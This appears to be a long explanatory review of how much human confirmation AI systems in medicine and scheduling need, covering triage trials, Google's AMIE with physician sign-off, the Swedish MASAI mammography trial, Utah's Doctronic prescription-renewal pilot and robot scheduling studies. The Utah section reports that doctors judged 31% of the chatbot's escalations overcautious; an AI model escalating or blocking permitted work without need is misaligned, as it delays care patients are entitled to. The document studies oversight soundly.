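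The result on personal values is harder to dismiss. The researchers scored each decision from −1 to +1 according to whether it agreed with the priorities the participant had stated beforehand. The averages ranged from −0.22 to 0.12, so decisions bore almost no relation to the stated values. This was true even of the autonomous agent, which used those values in its calculations. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this to their abstract questions, which they think did not make people reflect deeply enough. If so, an agent that follows its instructions exactly may still be following values the person would not act on.

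### When the advice is biased

Both triage experiments favoured patterns in which people took part in the decisions, but this protects patients from a faulty agent only if people notice the faults. In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving some participants sound advice and others biased advice in a simulated pandemic. The participants made the decisions and could have corrected the bias, but the results suggest that they did not. The researchers call the study exploratory, and it is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of how often people fail to correct biased advice.

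Van der Stigchel's earlier thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), reached the same conclusion with an agent that gave no explanations. Explanations might have helped, but the health professionals who received them in the 2021 experiment hardly read them, so adding them to a rushed task is unlikely to be enough.

*Do as AI say* (2021) reports experiments in which physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to reject inaccurate diagnostic advice, despite their medical training. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it. Physicians responded no differently when the researchers attributed the advice to an AI system rather than a person. Evidently, neither distrust of computers nor belief in their own superior judgement protected these physicians from bad advice.

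The form of an AI's advice can affect whether its bias carries over into people's decisions. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased algorithm recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of algorithm attached a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions remained unbiased. One of the researchers cautions in MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* that the unadvised participants may have had biases that the written cases were too weak to bring out.

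A description leaves the person to work out what to do, which may be why it is less likely to mislead them, but it may also help them less. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), only 12% of physicians initially gave the right answer to a triage question, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. The rest chose something less urgent. Physicians then revised their answers with AI assistance, and this question accounted for many of the gains in accuracy. A rule that made physicians more resistant to all advice would have prevented some of those gains.

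### An agent that interviews and a doctor who approves

In the triage simulations, patients got sicker during the time spent checking the agent. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement in which an agent, guardrailed AMIE, interviews a patient by text and a physician reviews the case later. Google built the agent on its language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it is far more flexible than the scripted triage agents. It has a great deal of autonomy in gathering and analysing information, but a physician must confirm any diagnosis or treatment advice before it reaches the patient.

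The agent first takes a medical history, lists possible diagnoses, asks questions to distinguish between them, and summarises the conversation so the patient can correct it. A separate component screens each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. If a patient asks whether the problem could be cancer, the agent replies that it cannot discuss specific possibilities. Another component then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The physician sees these beside the full transcript, can edit them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

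Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each run once with the agent, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold medical advice. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews, and other physicians graded the results. Vedadi and colleagues also used automated grading for some measures, including whether the correct diagnosis was listed first.

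| | Agent | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
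| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The agent did well, but the comparison with clinicians is less informative than it looks. Physicians normally discuss diagnoses as they go, and those in the study had not been trained to conduct text interviews while withholding their conclusions. The researchers, nearly all of whom work at Google, warn against using the figures to judge how well clinicians perform in practice. The results are better evidence that an agent can collect what a physician needs while keeping to a limited role.

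Reviewing the agent's cases took about 40% less physician time than full text-based consultations had taken in an earlier AMIE study, though this estimate is rough because it compares two separate studies. Review was also demanding. The agent's notes were longer than the clinicians' notes and took slightly longer to check, and physicians often shortened them. They commonly cut the agent's justification for its diagnosis. They may have found it useful while reviewing, but they evidently did not think it belonged in the record.

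The agent sometimes invented or lost details. In one case it overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewing physicians consistently corrected such mistakes. The physicians also often added tests or recommended more urgent care.

However, their edits did not improve the diagnoses overall. Judging from the percentages, edits improved the agent's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Graders also judged that the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. Edits generally improved the diagnosis when clinicians had conducted the interview.

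Part of this contrast is probably statistical, because a diagnosis that is already good has more room to get worse than to get better, whoever edits it. Reviewers and graders may also have wanted different things from a note, and the reviewers had no training in the task and could not contact the patient. But the result fits the problem of people overruling an agent without having a better answer. A physician who can spot an invented symptom will not necessarily choose a better diagnosis than an agent that ranks the right one first four times out of five. This suggests asking reviewers to check the note against the transcript and judge urgency, and to change the diagnosis only for a specific reason.

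The result also does not show that approval is unnecessary. Approval keeps a licensed professional accountable, and much of its medical value may lie in catching rare but dangerous errors, which an experiment with 60 scenarios could easily miss. If the agent made such an error once in every 200 consultations, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in 60. Estimating how many of these errors a reviewer would catch takes thousands of cases, and probably only services already treating real patients can provide that many.

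## Mammograms and prescription renewals: when a clinician stops checking every case

Two programs have reduced, or plan to reduce, how often clinicians check decisions about real patients. In a Swedish trial, one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms, and software chose which ones needed both. In Utah, a company's chatbot recommends whether to renew a prescription, and an agreement with the state would remove the need for a doctor's prior approval in stages. A radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, but in Utah's final stage doctors would check at most a tenth of renewals.

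### One reader or two

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Most women have no cancer, so the second reading usually confirms that there is nothing to find. A randomised trial called MASAI tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reading. Of the about 106,000 women who took part, half had standard double reading and half had AI-supported reading.

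In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, on a scale designed to put roughly a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks over suspicious masses and calcium deposits. Under the protocol, they were to call back women with the riskiest 1% of mammograms for more tests unless the software had made an obvious mistake.

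The software therefore directed the radiologists' attention but could not clear a mammogram by itself. The saving came from doing fewer second readings. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. If 90 women need one reading and 10 need two, the total is 110, or 45% fewer. The trial's interim results showed a 44% cut in readings, which would overstate the time saved if radiologists spent longer on each mammogram when they had marks to examine.

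Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, reported how many cancers each method missed. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

Sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

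| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found more cancers without more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but not significantly so, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did.

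The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found then, so those women gained time. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding these raises sensitivity but leads to unnecessary treatment, and only longer follow-up can show how common they were.

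The trial also changed both the number of readers and the information each reader had, so it supports the combination and does not show that a single radiologist without the marks would do as well. A radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully. The trial did not need to measure this directly, because cancers missed through inattention would tend to appear later as interval cancers and so are already reflected in its main result.

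### How Utah's chatbot renews a prescription

Utah can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products, and it did this for Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. The service covered by the agreement went live in January 2026.

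A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software reads the label and compares it with Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it works, whether it has caused side effects and what else the patient takes. It also asks about allergies, recent changes in health and any laboratory tests that are due. If medical guidelines support a renewal, the chatbot can issue one for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

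The chatbot must escalate a case to a doctor if the case falls outside the guidelines, is medically complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. A more recent prescription with a different dose is one trigger. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI system, can refer it to a doctor. Otherwise, escalation depends on the chatbot detecting a problem. If it doesn't ask about a new symptom and the patient doesn't mention it, that symptom won't trigger an escalation.

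The drug list covers about 190 common medicines, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) said the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo, the office proposed requiring laboratory results for four drugs on the list, the diuretic chlorthalidone and three drugs that prevent blood clots. It also proposed that the chatbot ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of the anti-clotting drugs and escalate after any "yes". The office recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical licensing board, lists one drug as removed.

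The chatbot may also have less information than the patient's regular doctor. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but not recent blood tests or a specialist's reasons for stopping a drug. The office considered requiring access to the patient's health record, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a telehealth doctor, and note their reasons when they decline.

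The office mainly argued that ordinary renewals are often approved with little information too. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests, and Utah pharmacists can supply some emergency refills without a doctor's authorisation. This is a fair objection to comparing the chatbot with an ideal doctor. But the office also conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

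### From approval to sampling

The agreement removes confirmation in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, a doctor must approve each renewal the chatbot proposes. In phase two, a doctor can still correct a mistake, but the patient may already have taken the drug. From phase three on, most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them, although pharmacists could still object. The company would also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

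According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), which credits Politico, doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state could still adopt a count by class.

The choice matters because the drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would require doctors to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the chatbot could act first. Counting 250 patients in total, across about 190 drugs, would give little more than one patient per drug if each renewed a single prescription. The most popular drugs would account for many of those renewals, so doctors could finish phase one without reviewing any renewals of some drugs.

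Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for those 1,000 patients.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must show consistent safety before phase one ends, so reaching 250 patients does not end it automatically. The agreement lists what Doctronic should measure, including how often doctors agree with the chatbot, but it sets no pass mark. The state therefore has to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

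Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one, with a doctor approving every renewal. The agreement was to last 12 months from signing and could be extended once by up to a year.

### The first results

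In May 2026, the state published figures for the first five months. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Accounts differ on how often doctors agreed with its recommendations, giving either 91% or 97%. Both figures come from the state's data sheet but measure different things.

The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually thought the request unnecessary. At least one of the two doctors accepted 97% of the recommendations.

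At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew. The first doctor would accept about 655 and question about 65. The second doctor would accept about 43 of those 65, leaving about 22 that neither accepted.

The 91% is the better measure of agreement, because a second review of only the questioned cases can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 accepted cases, they might have questioned some of those. According to the State of Utah's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, but the slides give no rate for either comparison. If doctors often disagree with each other about renewals, matching that level of agreement is a low standard.

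Doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. The state welcomed this caution in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. However, the 91% figure applies to the chatbot with its present cutoff for renewing. With a looser cutoff, the extra approvals would come from doubtful cases that it now escalates, where mistakes are presumably more common. Doctors would need to review a new set of cases after any such change.

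Some other signs are reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases where its doctors and the chatbot disagreed as minor-to-moderate risk at most. However, outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

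The agreement figures came from a small sample and from doctors who worked for Doctronic. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation, but the state has since begun one.

### The licensing board's request to stop

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to immediately suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

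The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. The Utah Department of Commerce also pointed to the escalation rule and its own power to cancel the pilot, and invited the board to examine the data. The two sides later formed a joint working group.

The state's answer is a reasonable defence of phase one, provided the reviews are thorough. It does little to defend the later phases, because the agreement would remove the safeguard it relies on. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, focused on this point in June, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. It argued that agreement rates alone could not show this.

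Removing approval also makes it less clear who is responsible for a bad renewal. Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic doctor just for being the named prescriber on the chatbot's renewals if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, so that the company would bear more of the risk as its doctors checked less.

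### Is agreement good evidence for removing the reviewer?

Agreement provides some evidence of safety. If doctors had rejected a third of the chatbot's recommendations, the state would have had good reason to stop the pilot. Doctors also questioned 9% of the recommendations and considered nearly a third of the escalations unnecessary, so they were not simply approving everything. But the state needs to know what would happen without a reviewer, and agreement can be high for several reasons that have little to do with safety.

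A doctor who reviews a recommendation already knows what the chatbot concluded. The American College of Physicians warned of automation bias, or undue trust in a computer's suggestion, and physicians in earlier experiments often failed to reject inaccurate diagnostic advice. A long run of sensible recommendations could make this worse, just as people who use language-model agents may come to approve prompts out of habit. Doctors would then agree with the chatbot more often as they checked less carefully, and the pilot would appear ready for the next phase even though the evidence for moving on had become weaker.

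Doctors also have the same information as the chatbot, so the published rate measures how often renewals were appropriate given what the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot didn't find out that a patient on a blood thinner had started taking ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding, a careful doctor reading the transcript could make the same mistake and approve the renewal. Asking a second doctor to read the same transcript would not help much.

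Dangerous errors may also be too rare to appear in the early phases, and the 60 scenarios used to test Google's interviewing agent could easily have missed them too. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a service handling 10,000 renewals a month in phase three would issue about ten dangerous ones. Doctors sampling 5–10% of renewals would see, on average, at most one of these a month, and they would still have to recognise it. Sampling at this rate can detect a general decline in quality, but it does very little to protect an individual patient.

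The Swedish trial avoided most of these problems by comparing two groups of women and waiting to see who developed cancer, so the researchers did not have to assume that the radiologists were right. If the researchers had only counted how often radiologists agreed with the software's scores, agreement could have been high even if both missed the same cancers.

Utah could get closer to this standard without abandoning its phases. Some doctors could decide from the patient's answers before seeing the chatbot's recommendation, which would show how much the recommendation influences them. Others could interview a random sample of patients to find out what the chatbot failed to ask. The state could also compare hospital visits, side effects and missed doses between Doctronic's patients and similar patients who renew in the usual way. Randomly assigning willing patients to one route or the other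 would be better still, because people who choose a chatbot may be healthier or more organised than those who don't.

Such a comparison might favour the chatbot. The agreement was partly a response to doctor shortages in most of Utah's counties, and patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. If busy doctors currently approve most requests after barely looking at them, removing their approval would lose little, and the chatbot's longer list of questions might catch problems they miss. Agreement rates can't be used to test this, because they leave out patients who renew through their usual doctor or not at all.

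The state could also set different rules for different drugs among the 190. Renewing an allergy tablet unnecessarily does little harm, so the state might need relatively little evidence before it lets doctors stop approving each renewal. For the anti-clotting drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has proposed a doctor's visit after about 90 days, then a doctor's review twice a year. Those checks would give doctors new information about the patient, which they don't get when they approve the chatbot's recommendation from its own transcript.

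## A labour ward: advice on assigning nurses and beds

Doctors in Utah's pilot mostly agreed with the chatbot, but nobody knew which of its recommendations were wrong. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by deliberately giving hospital staff bad advice. The staff ran a simulated labour ward while an agent recommended which nurse should look after each patient and which room the patient should go to.

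On a real ward, a resource nurse makes these decisions. There might be ten nurses, 20 rooms and 20 patients at once. A nurse can usually look after two patients, but only one if that patient is pushing or in the operating theatre. Nobody knows exactly when a patient will move to the next stage of labour. If the ward gets too busy, the resource nurse can call in more staff, or delay or cancel planned inductions and caesareans.

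Hospital robots that deliver supplies add to this work if the resource nurse has to tell them what to do. A robot that chose its own tasks would remove that burden but might choose badly. Gombolay and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which the agent makes suggestions and a person accepts or rejects them. They place this between levels 4 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation.

### Learning from the options experts passed over

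Scheduling software often searches for the schedule that scores best on a measure such as waiting time. A labour ward has too many possible schedules to search quickly, and nobody could write down the measure resource nurses are trying to improve. Experts can usually list what they consider, but find it harder to say how they weigh it. The researchers therefore had the system learn from examples of nurses' decisions. Seven resource nurses, none of whom took part in the later experiment, ran a simulated ward for two and a half hours in total, covering the equivalent of 60 hours on a real ward and making more than 3,000 decisions.

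The learning method, apprenticeship scheduling, compares the action an expert took with each alternative. Suppose a resource nurse assigns a new patient to Ana, who has no patients, when Beth has one and Carla has two. The system subtracts the features of each rejected option from those of the chosen one. For the number of patients, this gives 0 − 1 = −1 for Ana against Beth and 0 − 2 = −2 for Ana against Carla. The system labels these differences "better" and the reversed differences, +1 and +2, "worse". It doesn't compare Beth with Carla, because the nurse's choice doesn't show which of them would have come second. The real system used several features at once, including the type of patient, the type of bed, whether the bed was occupied and what each member of staff was already doing.

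The labelled differences train a decision tree, a series of simple tests that ends in a prediction. Given any two possible assignments, the tree predicts which one an expert would prefer. To make a recommendation, the system compares every possible assignment with every other one:

Score of an assignment = number of alternatives it beats

If the tree has learned to rank nurses with fewer patients higher, Ana scores 2, Beth scores 1 and Carla scores 0, so the system recommends Ana. The system compares only two options at a time, so it can still work when the number of patients or nurses changes.

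On the labour ward, the system only imitated experts, so it could learn their bad habits too. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) combines the same kind of learning with an optimiser that searches for the best schedule, but this requires someone who can define "best". *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) points out that experts develop their own rules of thumb, whereas traditional methods assume they all work in the same way. If some nurses kept a room free for emergencies and others filled every room, a system trained on both might do neither consistently.

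### Good and bad advice

Twenty-four doctors and nurses, all but one of them women, took part in the experiment. *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (Shah, Golen and colleagues, 2016) had already reported results for 17 participants. Each person ran the simulated ward for four ten-minute rounds, each representing four hours. In half the rounds, a small humanoid robot called Nao gave the advice aloud, with gestures. In the other half, a computer gave it in the same synthetic voice. The advice also appeared as text on screen in every round, and the buttons to accept or reject it did not work until the speech finished.

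Good advice was the assignment with the highest score. For bad advice, the researchers took the lowest-scoring assignment, which was typically impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. They randomly mixed this with advice that was possible but poor, such as sending a patient to triage after an operation. Some participants had two rounds of bad advice followed by two of good advice, others had the reverse, and none were told which they were getting.

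The researchers recorded whether participants accepted each recommendation. After every round, participants completed the twelve-statement trust questionnaire and rated the agent on qualities such as sociability.

| | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 176 of 203 (86.7%) |
| Good advice rejected | 20 of 208 (9.6%) | 27 of 203 (13.3%) |
| Bad advice accepted | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |

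The paper reports that participants accepted 90% of good advice overall, but the combined counts for the robot and the computer are 364 of 411, or 88.6%. No difference between the robot and the computer was statistically significant. Participants were very good at telling good advice from bad, with a d′ of about 2.4 for both the robot and the computer, compared with about 0.9 for the people without medical jobs who judged a language model's medical answers. Trust averaged 5.17 out of 7 after good advice and 3.22 after bad advice.

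Confirmation therefore worked well here, since participants blocked 371 of the 418 bad recommendations. But the experiment made bad advice fairly easy to spot, because impossible assignments are hard to miss. The quality of advice also stayed the same throughout a round, so a few absurd recommendations were enough to make participants suspicious of the rest. They would have no such warning before an isolated mistake by an agent that is usually right.

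Participants' acceptance of "good" advice also does not prove that the advice was good, as Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge. They had obstetric staff review what the system had learned, but "good" still meant the option that the system ranked highest. Participants may have been right to reject some of the 47 "good" recommendations that they turned down.

### Did having a body help?

The researchers had worried that people would trust a robot too much. In one earlier experiment they cite, people complied with unusual requests more readily when a robot was physically present than when it appeared on video. In another, every participant followed a robot during a simulated fire, even when it led them along unsafe routes. However, these participants were not experts in the task.

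Overall error rates were similar for the robot and the computer. The robot's apparent advantage came when the quality of advice changed between the second and third rounds.

| | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice accepted after a round of bad advice | 5 of 52 (9.6%) | 4 of 60 (6.7%) |
| Bad advice accepted after a round of good advice | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 9 of 51 (17.6%) |
| Good advice rejected after a round of good advice | 2 of 51 (3.9%) | 7 of 57 (12.3%) |
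| Good advice rejected after a round of bad advice | 7 of 56 (12.5%) | 9 of 50 (18.0%) |

People carried their expectations over from the previous round. Their acceptance of the computer's bad advice rose from 6.7% to 17.6% when good advice had come first. The increase was smaller with the robot and not statistically significant. Gombolay and colleagues concluded that the robot's physical presence, or embodiment, helped people adjust to the change in quality.

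The evidence for this is thin. The rise for the computer was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.036), and the two-sided test that the researchers used for the overall error rates would give about 0.07. The change for the robot was not significant, but that does not show that the two changes differed from each other. After the switch to bad advice, the gap between robot and computer was two accepted recommendations, and each figure in the table comes from only about six people. The researchers also report that errors with the computer after a switch were significantly higher than in the other conditions, but two of those three conditions involved no switch.

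If the benefit is real, it might be because a robot makes people consider advice more carefully, as the researchers suggest, which would help them notice that the advice has changed. Participants did take slightly longer to answer the robot (2.27 seconds compared with 2.14), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also suggest that experts may be less susceptible to the harmful effects of embodiment, which would explain why the robot did no harm but not why it helped. They did not test non-experts on the same task.

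Participants found the robot more sociable than the computer, but trusted the two about equally (4.22 compared with 4.16). The quality of the advice had less effect on their ratings of how deceptive, suspicious or secure the agent seemed when the agent was the robot. Gombolay and colleagues see this tolerance of errors as a good sign for adopting robots in hospitals. But it is a concern for calibrated trust, because people should become more suspicious when advice gets worse.

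### Three hours on a working ward

The team then tried the robot on a real labour ward. It used a camera to read the handwritten whiteboard that listed patients, nurses and rooms, and staff confirmed what it had read. In an earlier check, the software had recognised about 84% of handwritten names correctly. In the simulation the agent had interrupted with advice, but on the ward a person pressed a button on a laptop and asked a question, such as where to move the patient in a particular room, and the robot answered aloud.

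Three people asked the robot ten questions over three hours. Seven exchanges worked and three failed because of background noise. A doctor thought the robot could spread work more evenly, since in some hospitals junior nurses got the next patient while senior nurses kept only one. A resource nurse thought it could help new colleagues practise the role, and a labour nurse also thought it could be used for teaching. These were first impressions of a demonstration, which did not test whether the robot improved anyone's decisions.

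Participants in the main experiment received advice in every round, so it cannot show whether advice reduced their workload or made the ward run better than having no agent. The experiment also did not test autonomy, because the agent never assigned a nurse or a room by itself. Researchers did give a robot full control of a schedule in experiments with an assembly team, where a mistake would do far less harm.

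### Recent hospital systems

Newer scheduling systems automate more of the work, but studies of them have mostly compared software with manual scheduling, or one display with another, without varying how much control people have. Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, studied software that generated complete monthly rosters for 156 nurses at a Taiwanese hospital in 2023. The software also showed nurses which factors, such as fatigue or recent overtime, had most influenced their assignments. A committee of managers, technical staff, an ethicist, a lawyer and an elected nurse met monthly to review warnings about unfairness.

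The time spent on each month's schedule fell from 32 hours to 6, and the error rate fell from 18.3% to 4.8%, compared with the previous six months of manual scheduling. Average trust in the AI's recommendations rose from 2.8 to 4.1 out of 5. About half the nurses regularly looked at the explanations, and those who looked more often were more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the explanations. The study also had no comparison group, and the explanations were introduced together with the new rosters, so it cannot separate their effects.

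The fairness results need checking. New nurses' share of night shifts reportedly fell from 42.1% to 27.4%, close to their share of the workforce. But according to the published counts, they received exactly 69 assignments in each of four categories of unpopular shift before the change, and exactly 49 in each afterwards. Real counts would be very unlikely to match across all four categories both times.

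Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, isolated the effect of explanations. They gave 16 hospital staff in Germany, mostly ward managers who plan shifts, a rule-based system that suggested changes to a roster. Each judged six suggestions with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Most participants who engaged with the reasons found them useful, but the average number of suggestions accepted hardly changed (4.50 with reasons and 4.44 without).

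People did, however, look at the roster less when the system gave reasons. Eye tracking showed that its typical share of viewing time fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the suggestions rose. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. This would resemble the experiment on medical answers in which scores for each step of the reasoning reduced checking. But Rollwagen's team did not record which suggestions were wrong, so it is unclear whether looking less at the roster led to worse decisions.

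The same staff also struggled with forecasts that showed uncertainty as a shaded band around a line. When asked which days were most uncertain, they often chose the day when the band was highest instead of widest, even with instructions on the screen. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when the band was shown. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but they often could not tell which forecasts were uncertain.

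Planners in this study wanted a person to check the final roster, partly because colleagues have many personal wishes. Nurses and their managers interviewed for *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* also said that people should keep final responsibility. Human review is also useful in practice because generated schedules can miss things that head nurses know. At a Japanese hospital, a head nurse spent about a year correcting generated schedules so that developers could improve the system. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) reports that the system's rules still could not fully capture this knowledge, so the developers added a tool for changing the schedules.

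Learning from demonstrations doesn't entirely solve this problem, because a system can learn only from information it receives. *A quality of mercy is not trained* (2025), a field study of operating-room scheduling in a Canadian hospital, found that clerks knew which surgeons overbooked and which finished early. They also judged from notes and recent cancellations whether a patient was ready for surgery. If none of this is in the data, a system can't learn the reasons for the clerks' decisions, even from thousands of examples.

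Language models could let staff supply such information in ordinary words. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (2026) proposes that staff describe priorities and exceptions to a model, which drafts or revises a schedule. Conventional software would check the draft against fixed rules, and a person would have to approve it before the clinic used it. The researchers have tested the model on simulated and past cases but have not yet studied how staff would use or trust it.

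## An assembly team: letting a robot schedule the work

The labour-ward agent only recommended who should do what. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) let a robot assign the tasks. Participants preferred the robot to make all the assignments. The researchers had expected them to prefer choosing their own tasks while the robot assigned the rest, because having no say might make workers feel devalued and planning for the whole team might overwhelm them.

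The 24 participants came from around a university campus. Each built parts of a Lego model with a wheeled PR2 robot and a human assistant played by a researcher. The team had to fetch and build eight kits of parts, and fetching a kit included checking its contents. The participant and the assistant could do both jobs, but the robot could only fetch, and took two minutes each time.

Each participant completed three rounds, in varying order. In one, the participant assigned all 16 jobs on paper, using a list of how long each team member took. In another, participants chose only their own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned everything. The robot's software always decided the order of the jobs and told people when to start, so even in the "manual" round participants controlled only who did each job.

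### How the robot made a schedule

The researchers modelled the rules on factory work. Nobody could build a kit before someone had fetched it. The team had two fetching stations and two building stations, each with room for one worker. They had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, and had to complete one particular kit before fetching another. With three possible fetchers and two possible builders for each of eight kits, there were (3 × 2)⁸, or about 1.7 million, ways to assign the jobs, even ignoring their order.

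The robot used a scheduling algorithm called Tercio, which assigns the jobs first and orders them afterwards. For the assignment, it tries to minimise the load on the busiest worker:

Load on the busiest worker = largest total of expected job times given to any one worker

Suppose the participant builds a kit in 60 seconds and the assistant in 40, not counting fetching. The assistant could build all eight kits in 320 seconds. If the participant builds three and the assistant five, their loads are 180 and 200 seconds. No other split gives the busier of the two a smaller load.

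Tercio orders the jobs by stepping through time and picking, from those ready to start, the one with the earliest deadline. Before starting a job, it checks that the team could still meet all the other deadlines. If a worker starts fetching one kit at minute 0 and another at minute 3, their deadlines are minutes 10 and 13, so the first kit has priority. A well-balanced assignment can still produce a slow schedule, for instance if several workers need the same station at once. Tercio therefore excludes the assignments it has already tried and orders the jobs again using the next best one. In the experiment it did this 25 times and kept the best schedule.

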